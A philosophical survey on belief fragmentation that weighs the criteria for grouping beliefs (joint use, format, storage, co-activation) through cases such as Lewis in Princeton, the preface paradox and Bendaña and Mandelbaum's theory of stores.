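According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, Davidson denied that such divisions create several agents in one person. He described the self-deceiver's mind as "not wholly integrated". He also distinguished believing *p* and believing not-*p*, as Carlos does, from believing the contradiction "*p* and not-*p*", which Carlos does not believe.

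On the joint-use criterion, Davidson's boundary gives Carlos exactly two fragments if his two beliefs about the test are the only ones he can't combine. Each fragment contains one of those beliefs and everything else he believes, which seems a fair description of him. But suppose he deceives himself in the same way about ten unrelated matters. A fragment is a largest set of beliefs he can use together, so each one now contains one belief from each of the ten pairs, and he has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, fragments. It would be odd to say that Carlos has 1,024 bodies of information, and the number of fragments is a clumsy way to record ten conflicts.

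### Seven or eight facts

Carlos can't combine certain beliefs, but Schwarz objects that people more often fail because they have too many beliefs to combine. He imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. He knows that the opponent can move a bishop to a certain square, that he will then have to reply in one of two ways, and that each reply allows a mate. None of this would be news to him if someone pointed it out. In a typical case, he says, a person can put together two or three of the relevant facts and act on the result, but can't do the same with seven or eight. He knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this.

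To see how his objection affects the criterion, suppose someone has eight beliefs and can use any three of them together, but never four. Every set of three is then a largest usable set, and there are (8 × 7 × 6)/(3 × 2 × 1) = 56 of them. Each belief is in 21 of these sets, and each pair of beliefs is in six. None of the 56 looks like a fragment, because the three beliefs in each set are no more united than any other three.

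The count also behaves strangely as the limit changes:

| Most beliefs usable at once | Largest usable sets among eight beliefs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 56 |
| 4 | 70 |
| 5 | 56 |
| 6 | 28 |
| 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 |

Someone who learns to use four beliefs together in an inference instead of three has become better at combining beliefs, yet their number of fragments rises from 56 to 70.

A natural repair is to ask whether failures to combine beliefs depend on which beliefs are involved or only on how many. Suppose the eight beliefs concern two towns, four for each. The person can combine any three beliefs about the same town, but no more, and can't combine even two about different towns. The original criterion gives eight fragments, four sets of three for each town. A revised criterion counts a set as a fragment if the person can combine the beliefs in every group within it that is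 no larger than the limit, and if adding any other belief would make this false. This gives two fragments, one per town, which is surely the right answer. In a case like Schwarz's, it gives a single fragment with all eight beliefs.

But the repaired rule can produce inconsistent fragments. If someone can use any two of the three Princeton beliefs together, but never more than two beliefs at a time, the rule puts all three in one fragment, although they can't all be true. Nothing this person does shows whether they leave out the third belief because it conflicts with the other two or because they can't use three at once. The rule makes sense as a way of discounting limited capacity, but a theorist who wants consistent fragments will have to require consistency separately.

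The number of fragments also depends on how long an episode of reasoning lasts. A person limited to three premises can draw a conclusion from three beliefs, combine it with two more, and so on. After one step the reasoning has drawn on three of the eight original beliefs, after two steps five, after three seven, and after four all eight. So there are 56 fragments if an episode is a single step, but there may be just one if an episode can run to four steps.

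Schwarz gives a good example of what reasoning step by step can achieve. He explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3. A two-digit number with digits *a* and *b* is 10*a* + *b*, which equals 9*a* + (*a* + *b*). Since 9*a* is divisible by 3, the number and *a* + *b* leave the same remainder when divided by 3. Schwarz says that she already knew everything he told her and that the explanation only made it explicit. It would be strange to say that her knowledge of arithmetic had been in separate fragments until he spoke.

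### Chained entailments

Short inferential steps cause more trouble if fragments are closed under logic, as they are for Lewis and Stalnaker. Bjerring and Tang argue that if such a fragment contains even a little logical knowledge, it contains far too much of it.

Their argument grants Stalnaker's account of logical ignorance. All logical truths are true in exactly the same possible worlds, namely all of them, so a model that uses sets of worlds can't represent someone as knowing one logical truth but not another. Stalnaker's answer is that such a person doesn't know that a certain string of symbols expresses a truth. What a string expresses is an ordinary contingent fact, and people can be ignorant of it. Bjerring and Tang accept this and reason roughly as follows:

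1. A fragment is a set of possible worlds, and a person knows something in that fragment if it holds in every world in the set.
2. In one fragment, the person understands a few sentences and knows that each expresses a truth.
3. In the same fragment, the person knows some simple rules of inference, for example that if "A" and "If A, then B" both express truths, so does "B".
4. Whatever follows logically from what holds in a possible world also holds in that world.

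Suppose a sentence follows from the starting sentences by one use of a rule. The second and third premises imply that the starting sentences and the rule hold in every world in the fragment, so the fourth implies that the new sentence expresses a truth in all of those worlds. The first premise then implies that the person knows this. The new sentence can be used to derive another in the same way, and so on, so the person knows every sentence that anyone could prove from the starting ones with those rules, however long the proof. Two starting sentences and the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to yield extremely complicated results.

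One response is to deny that the sentences and the rules are ever in the same fragment. Bjerring and Tang call this extreme fragmentation and reject it. On this view, someone might know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, and still have no access to the rule that connects the two, so we could never count on people to draw even the most obvious conclusions.

Another response is that people know a rule in general but fail to recognise particular instances of it. This certainly happens in long formal proofs. Bjerring and Tang reply that people usually fail in this way because they haven't grasped the form of a sentence, whereas under the second premise the person understands the sentences.

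Elga and Rayo would likely reply that the next conclusion in the chain may not be salient. Bjerring and Tang answer with a chain built entirely from things the person already has in mind. The person first infers "S₁ and S₂" from S₁ and S₂, and then infers "S₂, and S₁ and S₂" from that conclusion and S₂. Every part of the last sentence was salient from the start, so it's hard to see why the whole sentence wouldn't be salient just because it is slightly longer.

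I think this is a good argument against fragments that are sets of worlds, but it doesn't refute the joint-use criterion, which doesn't require closure. A student may be able to use all the axioms of a system together as premises without being able to use a theorem she hasn't proved. In that case, the theorem isn't in the fragment. Dropping closure also removes one reason to expect fragments to overlap, since "A or B" no longer belongs automatically to every fragment that contains A or contains B. The drawback is that separation between fragments no longer explains why the student doesn't know the theorem, so the explanation has to come from how she reasons.

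### A machine that can't add up what it knows

In *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, Andrea Onofri accepts Bjerring and Tang's objection and concludes that limits on access come from the way a system processes its representations. He describes a machine that receives two logical formulas and applies a rule of inference to the first. If it turns the first formula into the second within a set time, it reports that the first entails the second. Otherwise it stops without an answer. Such a machine could report that *s*₁ entails *s*₂ and that *s*₂ entails *s*₃, but run out of time before deriving *s*₃ from *s*₁. People behave the same way with chained entailments, and a slow processor is enough to explain this without a divided store of information.

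Stalnaker's odd/even machine is a harder case. Its first version has components A and B but not C, which compares their results. Given 1571 and 1591, A registers that one number is odd, and B registers that the other is. Together these facts imply that the sum is even, but the machine can't act on this until Stalnaker adds C.

The first machine may have been fragmented, or it may only have lacked a processor. Stalnaker treats the information about the sum as distributed between two components, and contrasts it with information about whether 1571 is prime. Component A receives the entire number, so no relevant information is elsewhere, but the machine still can't act on whether the number is prime. Fragmentation can't explain that limit. Yet an engineer would fix both problems by adding a component, so we can't tell from the remedy which kind of problem it was. Onofri would explain both by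 processing alone.

We can use the joint-use criterion to tell them apart if we look at more than one task. A third machine might have A, B and a component that turns on a lamp when both numbers are even. It combines the results from A and B, but it still can't indicate whether the sum is even, because the lamp stays off both for two odd numbers and for one odd and one even. This machine lacks only a processor. In Stalnaker's first machine, by contrast, no operation takes both results as inputs. If A and B each control their own output, it's reasonable to say that that first machine has two fragments.

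People can combine beliefs in many ways, so the same test should work better for them. If someone can use two beliefs together for easy tasks but not for a hard one, they probably fail because the task is hard. A child who learns long division gains a new way of using what she knows about numbers, but she could already use those facts together in other sums. If someone can't use two beliefs together for any task, the beliefs are probably in different fragments.

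Everything that Egan imagines Lewis doing in Princeton, whether pointing north or walking between the street and the tracks, needs only one of the three beliefs at a time, so it doesn't show whether any two of them share a fragment. To find out, someone would have to ask him on Nassau Street which way the tracks run. Onofri suggests that he might well not say "east–west", since he may never have drawn that conclusion.

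### Resolving to quit

So far, inconsistency has been a reason to keep beliefs apart. Johnston argues that people sometimes reason from inconsistent beliefs together, and are right to. Her main case, which she takes from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, is someone who resolves to quit smoking after several failed attempts. Each thing this person might believe about the future seems to have something wrong with it:

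- "I will smoke again" fits the record, but makes the resolution pointless.
- "I won't smoke again" fits the fact that people control what they do, but ignores the record.
- Having no belief either way gives no help with decisions such as whether to throw out the cigarettes.
- Believing both is contradictory.

Johnston recommends believing both. The two beliefs come from different modes of reasoning, one for predicting behaviour from past behaviour and the other for planning action, and each mode has its own rules. She imagines Joseph, who is considering an expensive bet with a friend that he won't smoke for a month. To decide sensibly, he has to take account of both beliefs. If he could use only one, he would have to decide either as though he had never failed or as though he had no control over what he does.

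If Johnston is right about Joseph, he uses his two beliefs as premises in one episode of reasoning. On the joint-use criterion, they therefore share a fragment, and that fragment is inconsistent. Johnston makes a similar point about fragments defined by access. She does not object to the access view, because beliefs that a person uses in one episode are in the same access fragment by definition. She is arguing against the claim that people can reason only from one consistent fragment at a time. The joint-use criterion leaves open whether people's fragments are in fact consistent.

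Joseph shouldn't use his two beliefs in just any way, though, because in classical logic everything follows from them. Johnston accepts this, and holds that people can draw classical conclusions within one mode of reasoning but have no general permission to do so across modes. Joseph weighs the two beliefs against each other without deducing anything from their conjunction. "Serving as premises in one episode" therefore covers two relations, bearing on the same decision and entering into the same deduction, and Joseph's beliefs stand only in the first. Johnston notes that someone who finds two inconsistent figures while doing their taxes can't weigh them like this and has to find the mistake before going on.

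Joseph probably doesn't need the contradiction. Suppose he thinks there is a 70 percent chance that he'll smoke this month if he doesn't bet, and a 40 percent chance if he does. Under the bet, he pays his friend $900 if he smokes and gets nothing if he doesn't. Betting raises his chance of a smoke-free month by 30 percentage points, at an expected cost of 0.4 × $900 = $360. The bet is worth making if a smoke-free month is worth more than $1,200 to him. This calculation uses both his record and his ability to influence what he does, and its premises are consistent.

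Johnston mentions degrees of confidence and doubts that they would be enough for him to decide what to do. They seem to be enough for the bet, at least. A better reply for her would be that someone who sincerely resolves to quit can't simply predict whether he will, as he might for a stranger. That may be true of resolving, but it's less clear for betting, where some distance from oneself is probably useful.

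### The author who expects a mistake

Joseph's conflict involves only two beliefs, so a limit on how many he can use at once won't stop him from using both together. In the preface paradox, which the logician David Makinson introduced in 1965, such a limit may be the only thing that stops someone from using all the conflicting beliefs together. In Lai's version, Anna has written a history book and believes every claim in it, for example that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. She knows she is fallible, so she also writes in the preface that the book contains at least one false claim. Each belief seems rational, but they can't all be true.

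Lai argues that Anna isn't inconsistent, whether or not her beliefs form a unified system. If they do, she has every claim and its justification in mind at once, so she has no good reason to believe the preface. He compares her to the author of a two-sentence book, for whom it would be absurd to add that one of the sentences is false. If her beliefs aren't unified, the rule that a belief system should be consistent doesn't apply to her, because it assumes a unified system. Lai favours this second description, since no real person can keep a whole book in mind.

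Neither half of the argument is convincing. If a rule doesn't apply to someone, it doesn't follow that they satisfy it. An ambulance that is exempt from the speed limit may still be driving above it. And a perfectly unified thinker could have good reason to expect a mistake. Suppose the book makes 300 claims, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being true. The chance that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so Anna should be about 95 percent confident that the book contains an error. For a book with two claims, the chance of an error is only about 2 percent. This explains, without appealing to fragments, why the preface is sensible in a long book and absurd in a very short one. The explanation needs only an ordinary error rate of one in a hundred, so making room for error doesn't require us to take thieves and evil demons seriously, which Lai worries would lead to scepticism.

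The joint-use criterion doesn't identify a boundary in Anna's mind either. Counting the preface, she has 301 beliefs, and every set of 300 is consistent. If consistency were the only limit on what she could use together, she would have 301 fragments, each leaving out one belief. If she can use any three beliefs together but never four, she has 4,499,950 fragments. Under the repaired rule, which discounts limits on number, she has one inconsistent fragment containing all 301 beliefs. Anna avoids deriving a contradiction because the book is long, and her beliefs about the Berlin Wall aren't isolated from her other beliefs.

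These counts all assume that beliefs come in units, but "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and World War One is also called the Great War" could count as one belief or two. If beliefs are only sets of possible worlds, believing two claims in the same fragment is the same as believing their conjunction, and Anna's 300 historical claims amount to one very detailed proposition. A limit of three beliefs at a time therefore has a clear meaning only if a mind stores beliefs as separately encoded items.

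## Representational format and storage

If a mind stores beliefs as separately encoded items, the kind of code each item is in and the place where the mind keeps it can vary independently, just as one notebook can contain both sentences and sketch maps, and two notebooks can both be in English. So the idea that beliefs share a fragment when the mind holds them in the same way covers two criteria. On the format criterion, two beliefs share a fragment if they are in the same kind of code, such as a sentence, a map, an image or a motor routine. On the storage criterion, they share a fragment if they are in the same store, whatever their code.

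The format and storage criteria both apply to stored copies of beliefs. If each copy has just one format and is in just one store, each criterion partitions the copies, which access conditions and joint use usually fail to do.

### Slots, shoelaces and faces

Elga and Rayo describe a patient, known in the psychology literature as D.F., who has visual agnosia, a condition in which people can see but have trouble recognising what they see. Shown a surface with a diagonal slot, such a patient can't hold a card at the same angle as the slot or say what the angle is. But if she is asked to put the card in the slot, she turns it to the correct angle as she reaches out. D.F. also couldn't report the width of a block, but she opened her finger and thumb to the right width before picking it up.

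D.F. can't hold up a card at the matching angle, and because that is a movement too, the difference between a motor code and a verbal one doesn't explain what she can and can't do. Her code for the angle would have to be more specific, perhaps one for reaching towards a target. Such a code may well exist. Mel Goodale and David Milner, who studied D.F., think the brain has separate visual systems for perceiving objects and for guiding actions. But when codes are this specific, it's hard to distinguish a format from a task, and the format criterion begins to look the same as access conditions.

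D.F. also differs from Lewis in Princeton because she has no second, conflicting belief about the angle. She has the information for one purpose but not for others. Information about the angle that only guides a reach may not be a belief at all, in which case the division in her mind is vertical.

Shoe-tying is a more ordinary case. Elga and Rayo ask whether your usual method involves looping the cord around your right thumb. Some people who tie their shoes every morning can't say straight away. According to Elga and Rayo, the information is part of a motor memory sequence, and people have to tie a shoe or imagine tying one to extract it. So people can convert the information from one code to another, but it takes a moment.

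In another of their examples, the two codes conflict. To turn right, a cyclist typically steers left first. All competent cyclists can do this, but most would say to steer right if asked to explain it. The conflict can last a lifetime, presumably because ordinary cycling never requires them to compare the routine with the explanation.

Format might also explain the behaviour of Elga and Rayo's witness to a crime. She confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but just as confidently produces a fat, beardless face with a police sketch artist. Maybe she recognises faces by comparing them with a stored image and instructs the artist from a stored description. But she might equally have two stored images, one of them of a bystander. Elga and Rayo's access table would be the same either way, since it lists only which face is available to her for each task.

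Testing whether format matters here would require changing the format while keeping the task the same. For example, the police could ask the witness to choose among written descriptions of several men, as well as among the men themselves. If she picked the thin, bearded man in person and the fat, beardless one on paper, a difference in format would be a good explanation.

### Two maps, and a map with a sentence

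Two beliefs can share a format and still belong to different fragments. Both pages of Lewis's atlas are maps. If all maps belonged to one fragment, his beliefs about the tracks and the street would again be grouped with his belief that the two are parallel, which they contradict. That fragment would also include his maps of every other town. Elga and Rayo's two phone books also share a format, though they suit different questions.

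A theorist could divide formats more finely, so that a map with the street at the top had a different format from one with the railroad at the top. Bilingual people would then presumably have separate formats for sentences in each language. This brings back the grain problem. And if the only reason for assigning Lewis's maps to different formats is that they guide different behaviour, the difference in format can't explain the behaviour.

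Beliefs in different formats, such as maps and sentences, can also work together. Suppose a woman has a mental map of her town, and someone tells her that the bridge on Mill Lane is closed. If she relied only on the map, she would try to cross that bridge, and the sentence doesn't give her another route. She uses both and takes the other bridge. If sharing a fragment depends at all on being used together in reasoning, her map and her belief that the bridge is closed share one.

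A defender of the format criterion could reply that the thinker first turns the sentence into a mark on the map, so the reasoning itself uses only one code. That may be true, but she had stored the map and the sentence in different codes, and she could use them together because the conversion was easy. This suggests a weaker view, on which differences in format create boundaries when converting between formats is too hard.

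Schwarz suggests something like this when he discusses people who fail to see the consequences of what they know. He describes them as needing information in a specific format and having to retrieve it from a database that stores information in many formats. They may fail because the conversion is too hard or because the relevant part of the database is poorly indexed. Schwarz doesn't offer this as a definition of a fragment, but it could easily be turned into one.

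Suppose a person has to answer a question in words and has three relevant facts. One is already in a sentence, so it needs no conversion. Another is on a mental map and takes two seconds to put into words. The last is part of a motor routine and takes four seconds. If the person converts one fact at a time, the time limit determines what they can use:

| Time available | Facts the person can put into words |
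|---|---|
| Less than 2 seconds | The sentence |
| At least 2 but less than 4 seconds | The sentence and the map fact |
| At least 4 but less than 6 seconds | The sentence and either of the others, but not both |
| 6 seconds or more | All three |

A five-second limit gives two overlapping fragments, and a seven-second limit gives one. The task also matters, because conversion can be slower in one direction than the other. Most people who know a knot can describe it after tying it once or twice, but learning to tie one from a written description takes much longer.

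So ease of combination doesn't determine whether two beliefs share a fragment unless we set a time limit, and the formats don't determine what that limit should be. If combining two facts in the same format always took less than half a second and combining two facts in different formats always took more than three, any limit between those figures would sort pairs of beliefs in the same way. Psychologists could check for such a gap by measuring response times. The woman with the map is a reason to doubt there is one, since she can probably take account of the closed bridge almost at once. Ease of combination does explain why imagining a shoe helps people answer the question about their thumb, but it seems better at explaining why some boundaries exist than where they are.

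### Bendaña and Mandelbaum's stores

Bendaña and Mandelbaum have the most detailed theory of fragments as stores. They set it against a traditional picture, the web of belief, in which all of a person's beliefs form a single network. Their theory consists of five theses, and each replaces a thesis about the web:

| Question | Web of belief | Bendaña and Mandelbaum |
|---|---|---|
| How many stores are there? | One | Many separate data structures, each accessible independently of the others (Isolation) |
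| What happens to conflicting beliefs? | Whenever a belief changes, all the others adjust to stay consistent with it | Conflict within a fragment triggers revision, but conflict between fragments need not (Inconsistency) |
| How does a person revise beliefs? | In a way that is sensitive to the whole set | Normally within one fragment at a time (Locality) |
| Are there copies? | No | Different fragments may hold copies of the same belief (Redundancy) |
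| Which beliefs are hardest to change? | Those whose loss would require the most other changes | Those with the most copies (Multiple Resistance) |

On the web picture, beliefs about logic and arithmetic should be the hardest to give up, since so much else depends on them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that beliefs like "I am a good person" are even harder to give up. Someone who hears that mathematicians have an algebra in which 2 + 2 needn't equal 4 may just be curious, but would react much more strongly to hearing that expert ethicists had judged them a very bad person. Storing copies of a belief in different fragments would explain this, because if someone has ten copies and the evidence against the belief reaches only the active fragment, the other nine copies remain.

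In the extreme case, every fragment would contain a copy of such a belief. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also allow that these beliefs may be built into the mind's architecture, in which case they wouldn't belong to any particular fragment.

One proposal is that fragments have headings, like labelled folders, and that a heading is normally the person's concept of a place. Events around the person trigger a search through the headings, not through the contents of every fragment. For example, suppose you go into a new café called Bar Bert and learn the word "pusillanimous". You come to believe that cowards are pusillanimous, and that the word is a needlessly pretentious synonym. Both beliefs would go into a new fragment headed "Bar Bert", so you would recall them faster if something reminded you of the café first.

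Later, a friend in another new café, Cafe Cat, tells you some news about Bar Bert. The news goes into the Cafe Cat fragment. If someone then mentions Bar Bert, you open the Bar Bert fragment, even if the Cafe Cat fragment has more information about Bar Bert. Fragments therefore group information by where you learned it, at least at first.

A person can change this grouping. In the warbler example, you are a regular at Bar Bert and learn there that warblers pass through New York in May on their spring migration. This information goes into your Bar Bert fragment too. If warblers matter to you and you have attention to spare, you may also copy it into a new fragment headed "warbler".

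Now suppose you are looking at birds in a park and wonder when the warblers come through. According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, you search in this order:

1. the fragment that is already active, which is usually the one for your surroundings;
2. a fragment headed "warbler";
3. a fragment headed by something else you notice or have in mind, such as trees or New York, with the most recently active one first;
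4. your largest fragment, meaning the one with the most links between beliefs.

If you never made a copy, the answer is only in the Bar Bert fragment. In the park, you will find it if that is your largest fragment. Otherwise you probably won't, even though you could have answered straight away in the café.

If you did make a copy, you find the answer at the second step. Suppose another birdwatcher tells you that the migration now peaks in April. The warbler fragment is active, so you correct the copy there. The copy in the Bar Bert fragment still has May, and a search in the café begins with that fragment. The theory therefore seems to predict that you'll say April in the park and May over coffee the next day. People sometimes keep using information after accepting a correction, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum rely on experiments that show this. But it's hard to believe that a keen birdwatcher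 would do it with news about warblers. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that people who care about a subject update more copies, but they would then need to explain how the update reaches fragments that aren't active.

### How many rooms has a café?

If new environments open new fragments, the number of fragments depends on what counts as a new environment. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that, other things being equal, a person opens one for each new room. They also say that a first visit to Spain opens a fragment for Spain and others for particular places, such as the Madrid airport. They expect the Spain fragment to contain less than the fragments for individual cities, much as people know more about birds than about animals in general. It isn't obvious whether the back room of Bar Bert should have its own fragment.

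This is the grain problem again, but Bendaña and Mandelbaum have a better answer to it than Elga and Rayo, because their headings are the believer's own concepts rather than the theorist's. Her beliefs about the back room belong to the Bar Bert fragment if she thinks of the room as part of Bar Bert, but not if she thinks of it as a separate place. It is still hard to find out which concept she was using, since on one evening she might think of the same room as Bar Bert, as somewhere warm, and as the place where her sister is late again.

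A deeper problem is what makes something a single store. Bendaña and Mandelbaum assume that this depends at least partly on the pattern of access it allows, so they treat two stores and one store with limited access alike.

It is hard to find evidence that would separate bad search from bad organisation. To see why, suppose two engineers each have a complete record of which beliefs every cue brings back for a certain person. One builds a machine with a separate store for each set of beliefs in the record, copies any belief that appears in several sets, and adds a switch that opens the right store for each cue. The other puts all the beliefs in one store and writes a search program that returns the right ones for each cue. Both machines match the record perfectly, so we can't tell from the record which of them is more like the person.

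We can learn more by changing a belief. If Lewis learns on the train that Nassau Street and the tracks aren't parallel, his answer should change on the street as well, unless he has a second copy of the old belief. But this test can't show that he has more than one store, since a single store can contain two copies with different labels. So the claim that people have redundant copies is easier to test than the claim that they have isolated stores.

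Anatomy can sometimes help identify separate stores. Elga and Rayo discuss a patient whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected. An experimenter shows him a chicken in his left visual field and a shovel in his right. When asked what he sees, he says a shovel, but when asked to hand over a toy similar to what he sees, he hands over a chicken. The disconnection gives us a physical reason to think that the information is in two places. But few people have had this operation, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum intend their claim to be about how the mind processes information, however the brain does it, so one store could be spread over several brain regions, and one region could contain several stores.

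*Fragmentation and Some Applications* (Bendaña 2024) defines a minimal version of fragmentation that doesn't mention separate stores. It requires only that access to information be selective and depend on certain variables, so that not everything is always available. Leaving out stores seems wise given the earlier concession. But if patterns of access determine what counts as one store, the storage criterion needs a way to choose which differences in access matter. This was also the main problem with access tables.

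### Merging

The contents of a fragment can also change when a person uses it. If a single fragment contains both a belief and its negation, Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect the person to feel cognitive dissonance and eventually change one of the beliefs. If the two beliefs are in different fragments and only one fragment is active, the person feels no dissonance and changes neither belief. People usually avoid dissonance this way, because a fragment stays inactive unless a search for its heading finds it.

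A reminder can activate both fragments at once. Under Bendaña and Mandelbaum's principle of Merge, the mind then deletes one of the conflicting beliefs, deactivates it, or sequesters it by moving it to another fragment and cutting its connections. It then combines what is left into a new, consistent fragment.

Merging fragments doesn't always reduce their number. Suppose one fragment contains *p* and *q*, and another contains not-*p* and *r*. If the mind deletes not-*p* when it merges them, one fragment remains, containing *p*, *q* and *r*. If it sequesters not-*p* in a new fragment, there are still two fragments, and the person's beliefs as a whole are still inconsistent. Bendaña and Mandelbaum doubt that people ever erase a belief just because they have lost their evidence for it, so sequestering may be common.

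Egan suspects that their theory can't explain how two fragments could guide behaviour at the same time, as in the case of Ron, who plays good chess while giving bad advice. If his surroundings determine which fragment is active, he should have only one active fragment in the common room. Merge adds a second problem, because two active fragments with conflicting ideas about strategy should merge, and then either Ron's advice would improve or his play would suffer. The best reply is probably that his skill at the board is in a different format from his advice, and that the mind doesn't detect conflicts between formats. This reply relies on differences in format as well as separate stores.

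Merge also complicates testing whether two beliefs share a fragment. The obvious test is to ask a question that requires both beliefs. But such a question makes both active, and if they are in separate fragments with conflicting contents, the fragments may merge. Someone who answers correctly may have had one fragment all along, or two that merged when the question was asked.

Merging conflicting fragments should leave a trace, so an experimenter could still test for a boundary between them. The experimenter could ask about each belief separately in its usual setting, then ask the joint question, and then repeat the separate questions. If Lewis pointed in conflicting directions before the joint question but not afterwards, that would be good evidence that there had been a boundary. If his answers stayed the same throughout, there may never have been one.

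This test doesn't work for fragments that agree with each other, since Merge applies only to conflicting ones. It also can't rule out a possibility that Bendaña and Mandelbaum mention in a footnote, that fragments synchronise without merging, so that they agree for now but can disagree later. To rule that out, the experimenter would have to teach Lewis something new in one place and see whether he could use it in the other.

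Merge has at least one apparent counterexample. Aronowitz recalls a passage in the *Confessions* where Augustine has come to accept that God is immaterial but can't stop thinking of God as spread out in space. He tries to drive the images away, but they come straight back. Both ways of thinking must have been active while he struggled, but they didn't merge into one consistent view.

Aronowitz suggests that the difference between visual and abstract thinking may explain how the division in Augustine's beliefs survived his noticing it. Format seems most useful to a theory of storage here. Two fragments might fail to merge because one contains images and the other sentences, and deleting a sentence doesn't delete an image. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could also deny that Augustine believed what he pictured. That's reasonable, but his own description makes the images sound harder to dismiss than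 ordinary imaginings.

### Mental files

Another theory in philosophy and psychology is that the mind groups information into files. *Les fichiers mentaux* (Murez 2019) defines mental files as representations that pick out particular individuals and collect information about them. Psychologists have used a similar idea to study vision. An "object file" tracks one thing that a person sees and stores information about its features (Murez and Recanati 2016, *Mental Files*). The visual system has to determine whether something it detects now is the same object as before, and so belongs in the same file.

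A file and a fragment can have the same name and different contents. Suppose you read on the door of Bar Bert that it closes at six, and hear in Cafe Cat that it has a new owner:

| What you learn | Where you learn it | Mental file | Bendaña and Mandelbaum's fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar Bert closes at six | Bar Bert | Bar Bert | Bar Bert |
| Bar Bert has a new owner | Cafe Cat | Bar Bert | Cafe Cat |
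| Cowards are pusillanimous | Bar Bert | None, since it isn't about an individual | Bar Bert |

Sorting beliefs by file doesn't put each belief in exactly one group. A general belief about cowards has no file of its own, while the belief that Nassau Street is parallel to the tracks should be in at least two files, one for the street and one for the tracks.

Different files don't imply different fragments either. Aronowitz gives the example of someone who doesn't realise that Havel the playwright and Havel the politician are the same man. This person could wonder whether the playwright had ever met the politician, and that single thought would use both files. Conversely, Lewis thought of Nassau Street as the same street in both of his fragments. Aronowitz says that work on fragments emphasises differences in what a person takes to be true, whereas work on files emphasises different ways of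 thinking of one object.

Files raise some of the same problems as fragments. Suppose the person learns that there is only one Havel and merges the two files. The merged file continues both the playwright file and the politician file. If continuing a file meant being the same file, the two original files would have been the same file, and they weren't. *The metaphysics of mental files* traces apparent failures of transitivity to such merging and to splitting. The same reasoning applies to Bendaña and Mandelbaum's fragments. Even if stores form a perfect partition at every moment, a merged fragment can't be identical to both of the fragments it came from.

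In *Mental files and identity* (2014), Recanati allows two files to be linked rather than merged, so that information can pass between them while they remain separate. Bendaña and Mandelbaum make a similar suggestion about synchronising fragments. Linking makes files harder to count, because two files with a fast enough link will behave much like one.

According to *Understanding the mental file framework*, an entry in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, critics object that mental file theory doesn't give adequate conditions for the identity and persistence of files. So we can't solve the individuation problem for fragments just by borrowing the solution for files.

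In *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, Murez nonetheless argues that we need both fragments and files, which have distinct and complementary roles in explanation. He defends a model of belief that includes both, and addresses the dilemma that each notion is either lightweight or refuted.

If having a single mental file on Havel just means being disposed to treat various pieces of information as being about one man, the file doesn't explain the disposition. Some philosophers accept this and say that people do something like filing without having any files. A theory that treats files as a substantial psychological kind, on the other hand, risks lacking empirical support. Murez, Smortchkova and Strickland (2020), in *The Mental Files Theory of Singular Thought*, consider the most ambitious version, on which a single natural kind underlies all thinking about particular individuals and no other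 thinking. They conclude that the available psychological data don't support it. This doesn't refute the theory, and they still see promise in studying how the ability to track objects in perception relates to higher-level thought about individuals.

A theory of fragments could avoid both dangers with the more modest claim that people keep separate copies of some beliefs, and that correcting one copy can leave another unchanged. This doesn't require all human beliefs to be in stores of one kind, with headings that name places. It is still a stronger claim than that people behave differently in different places, because it predicts what will happen after a correction. Psychologists could also find that it's true of stray facts from cafés and false of what birdwatchers know about warblers.

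## Behavioural co-activation

On the criterion of behavioural co-activation, two beliefs share a fragment if they tend to guide behaviour on the same occasions. A theorist can apply this criterion even without being able to tell whether the beliefs are in one store or two, by recording which beliefs guide a person's behaviour and when.

Shared access is different, because it concerns what would be available to a person if a certain situation arose. Suppose a cook in Dublin once took a first-aid course and could recall how to treat a burn or a snakebite whenever someone needed help. The two beliefs are available to her in the same conditions. But she acts on the one about burns every few weeks and has never used the one about snakebites, since Ireland has no wild snakes. The two have never been active together, and the belief about snakebites has no rate of co-activation with any other belief,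 because it has never been active at all.

If she moved to Queensland, the rates would change even if her memory didn't. A defender of the criterion could count the occasions she might encounter as well as those she has encountered, and "tend to" suggests something like this. But the defender would then have to decide how likely each kind of occasion is, which presumably depends on where she lives.

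An occasion also has to be a piece of behaviour rather than a stretch of time, because Ron makes his good moves and gives his bad advice in the same minutes. This brings back the grain problem when it's unclear where one act ends and the next begins.

### What does "active" mean?

Norby's argument against fragments depends on this question. He first asks what a fragment could be, psychologically, and for this purpose treats beliefs as stored memories. His reasoning is roughly:

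1. How readily a memory comes back depends on how recently and how often the person has retrieved it, and on what cues are present.
2. These factors vary among memories within a single memory system.
3. So two beliefs in one system can guide behaviour in different circumstances.
4. Beliefs that guide behaviour in different circumstances belong to different fragments.
5. So the boundaries of fragments cut across the divisions that psychologists draw.

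Many psychologists think that people have one memory system for living things and another for objects such as tools. Someone might believe that octopuses have eight legs, that octopuses aren't arachnids, and that any creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus might activate her beliefs about octopuses but not her belief that eight-legged creatures are arachnids, so she never notices the conflict. Her beliefs would count as fragmented even if they were all stored in the system for living things.

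A fragment might instead be a region of a network. In spreading activation models of memory, activating one item partly activates the items linked to it, which in turn activate others. Norby doubts that this helps, because two beliefs can be closely associated in one respect and not in another, and the links between them can be temporary, tied to a context, or stronger in one direction.

Fragments could still be a way of modelling people, which Norby considers next. A useful model should connect belief with behaviour, and he suggests a law that might do so: if you believe *p*, then whenever the fragment containing that belief is active, you will be disposed to reason and behave as if *p* is true.

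But for a fragmentationist, a fragment is active when its beliefs guide behaviour, and beliefs guide behaviour when the person is disposed to act as if they are true. On this definition, the law amounts only to the claim that someone disposed to act as if *p* and its companions are true is disposed to act as if *p* is true. That must be true, but it doesn't help predict what Lewis will do on the train.

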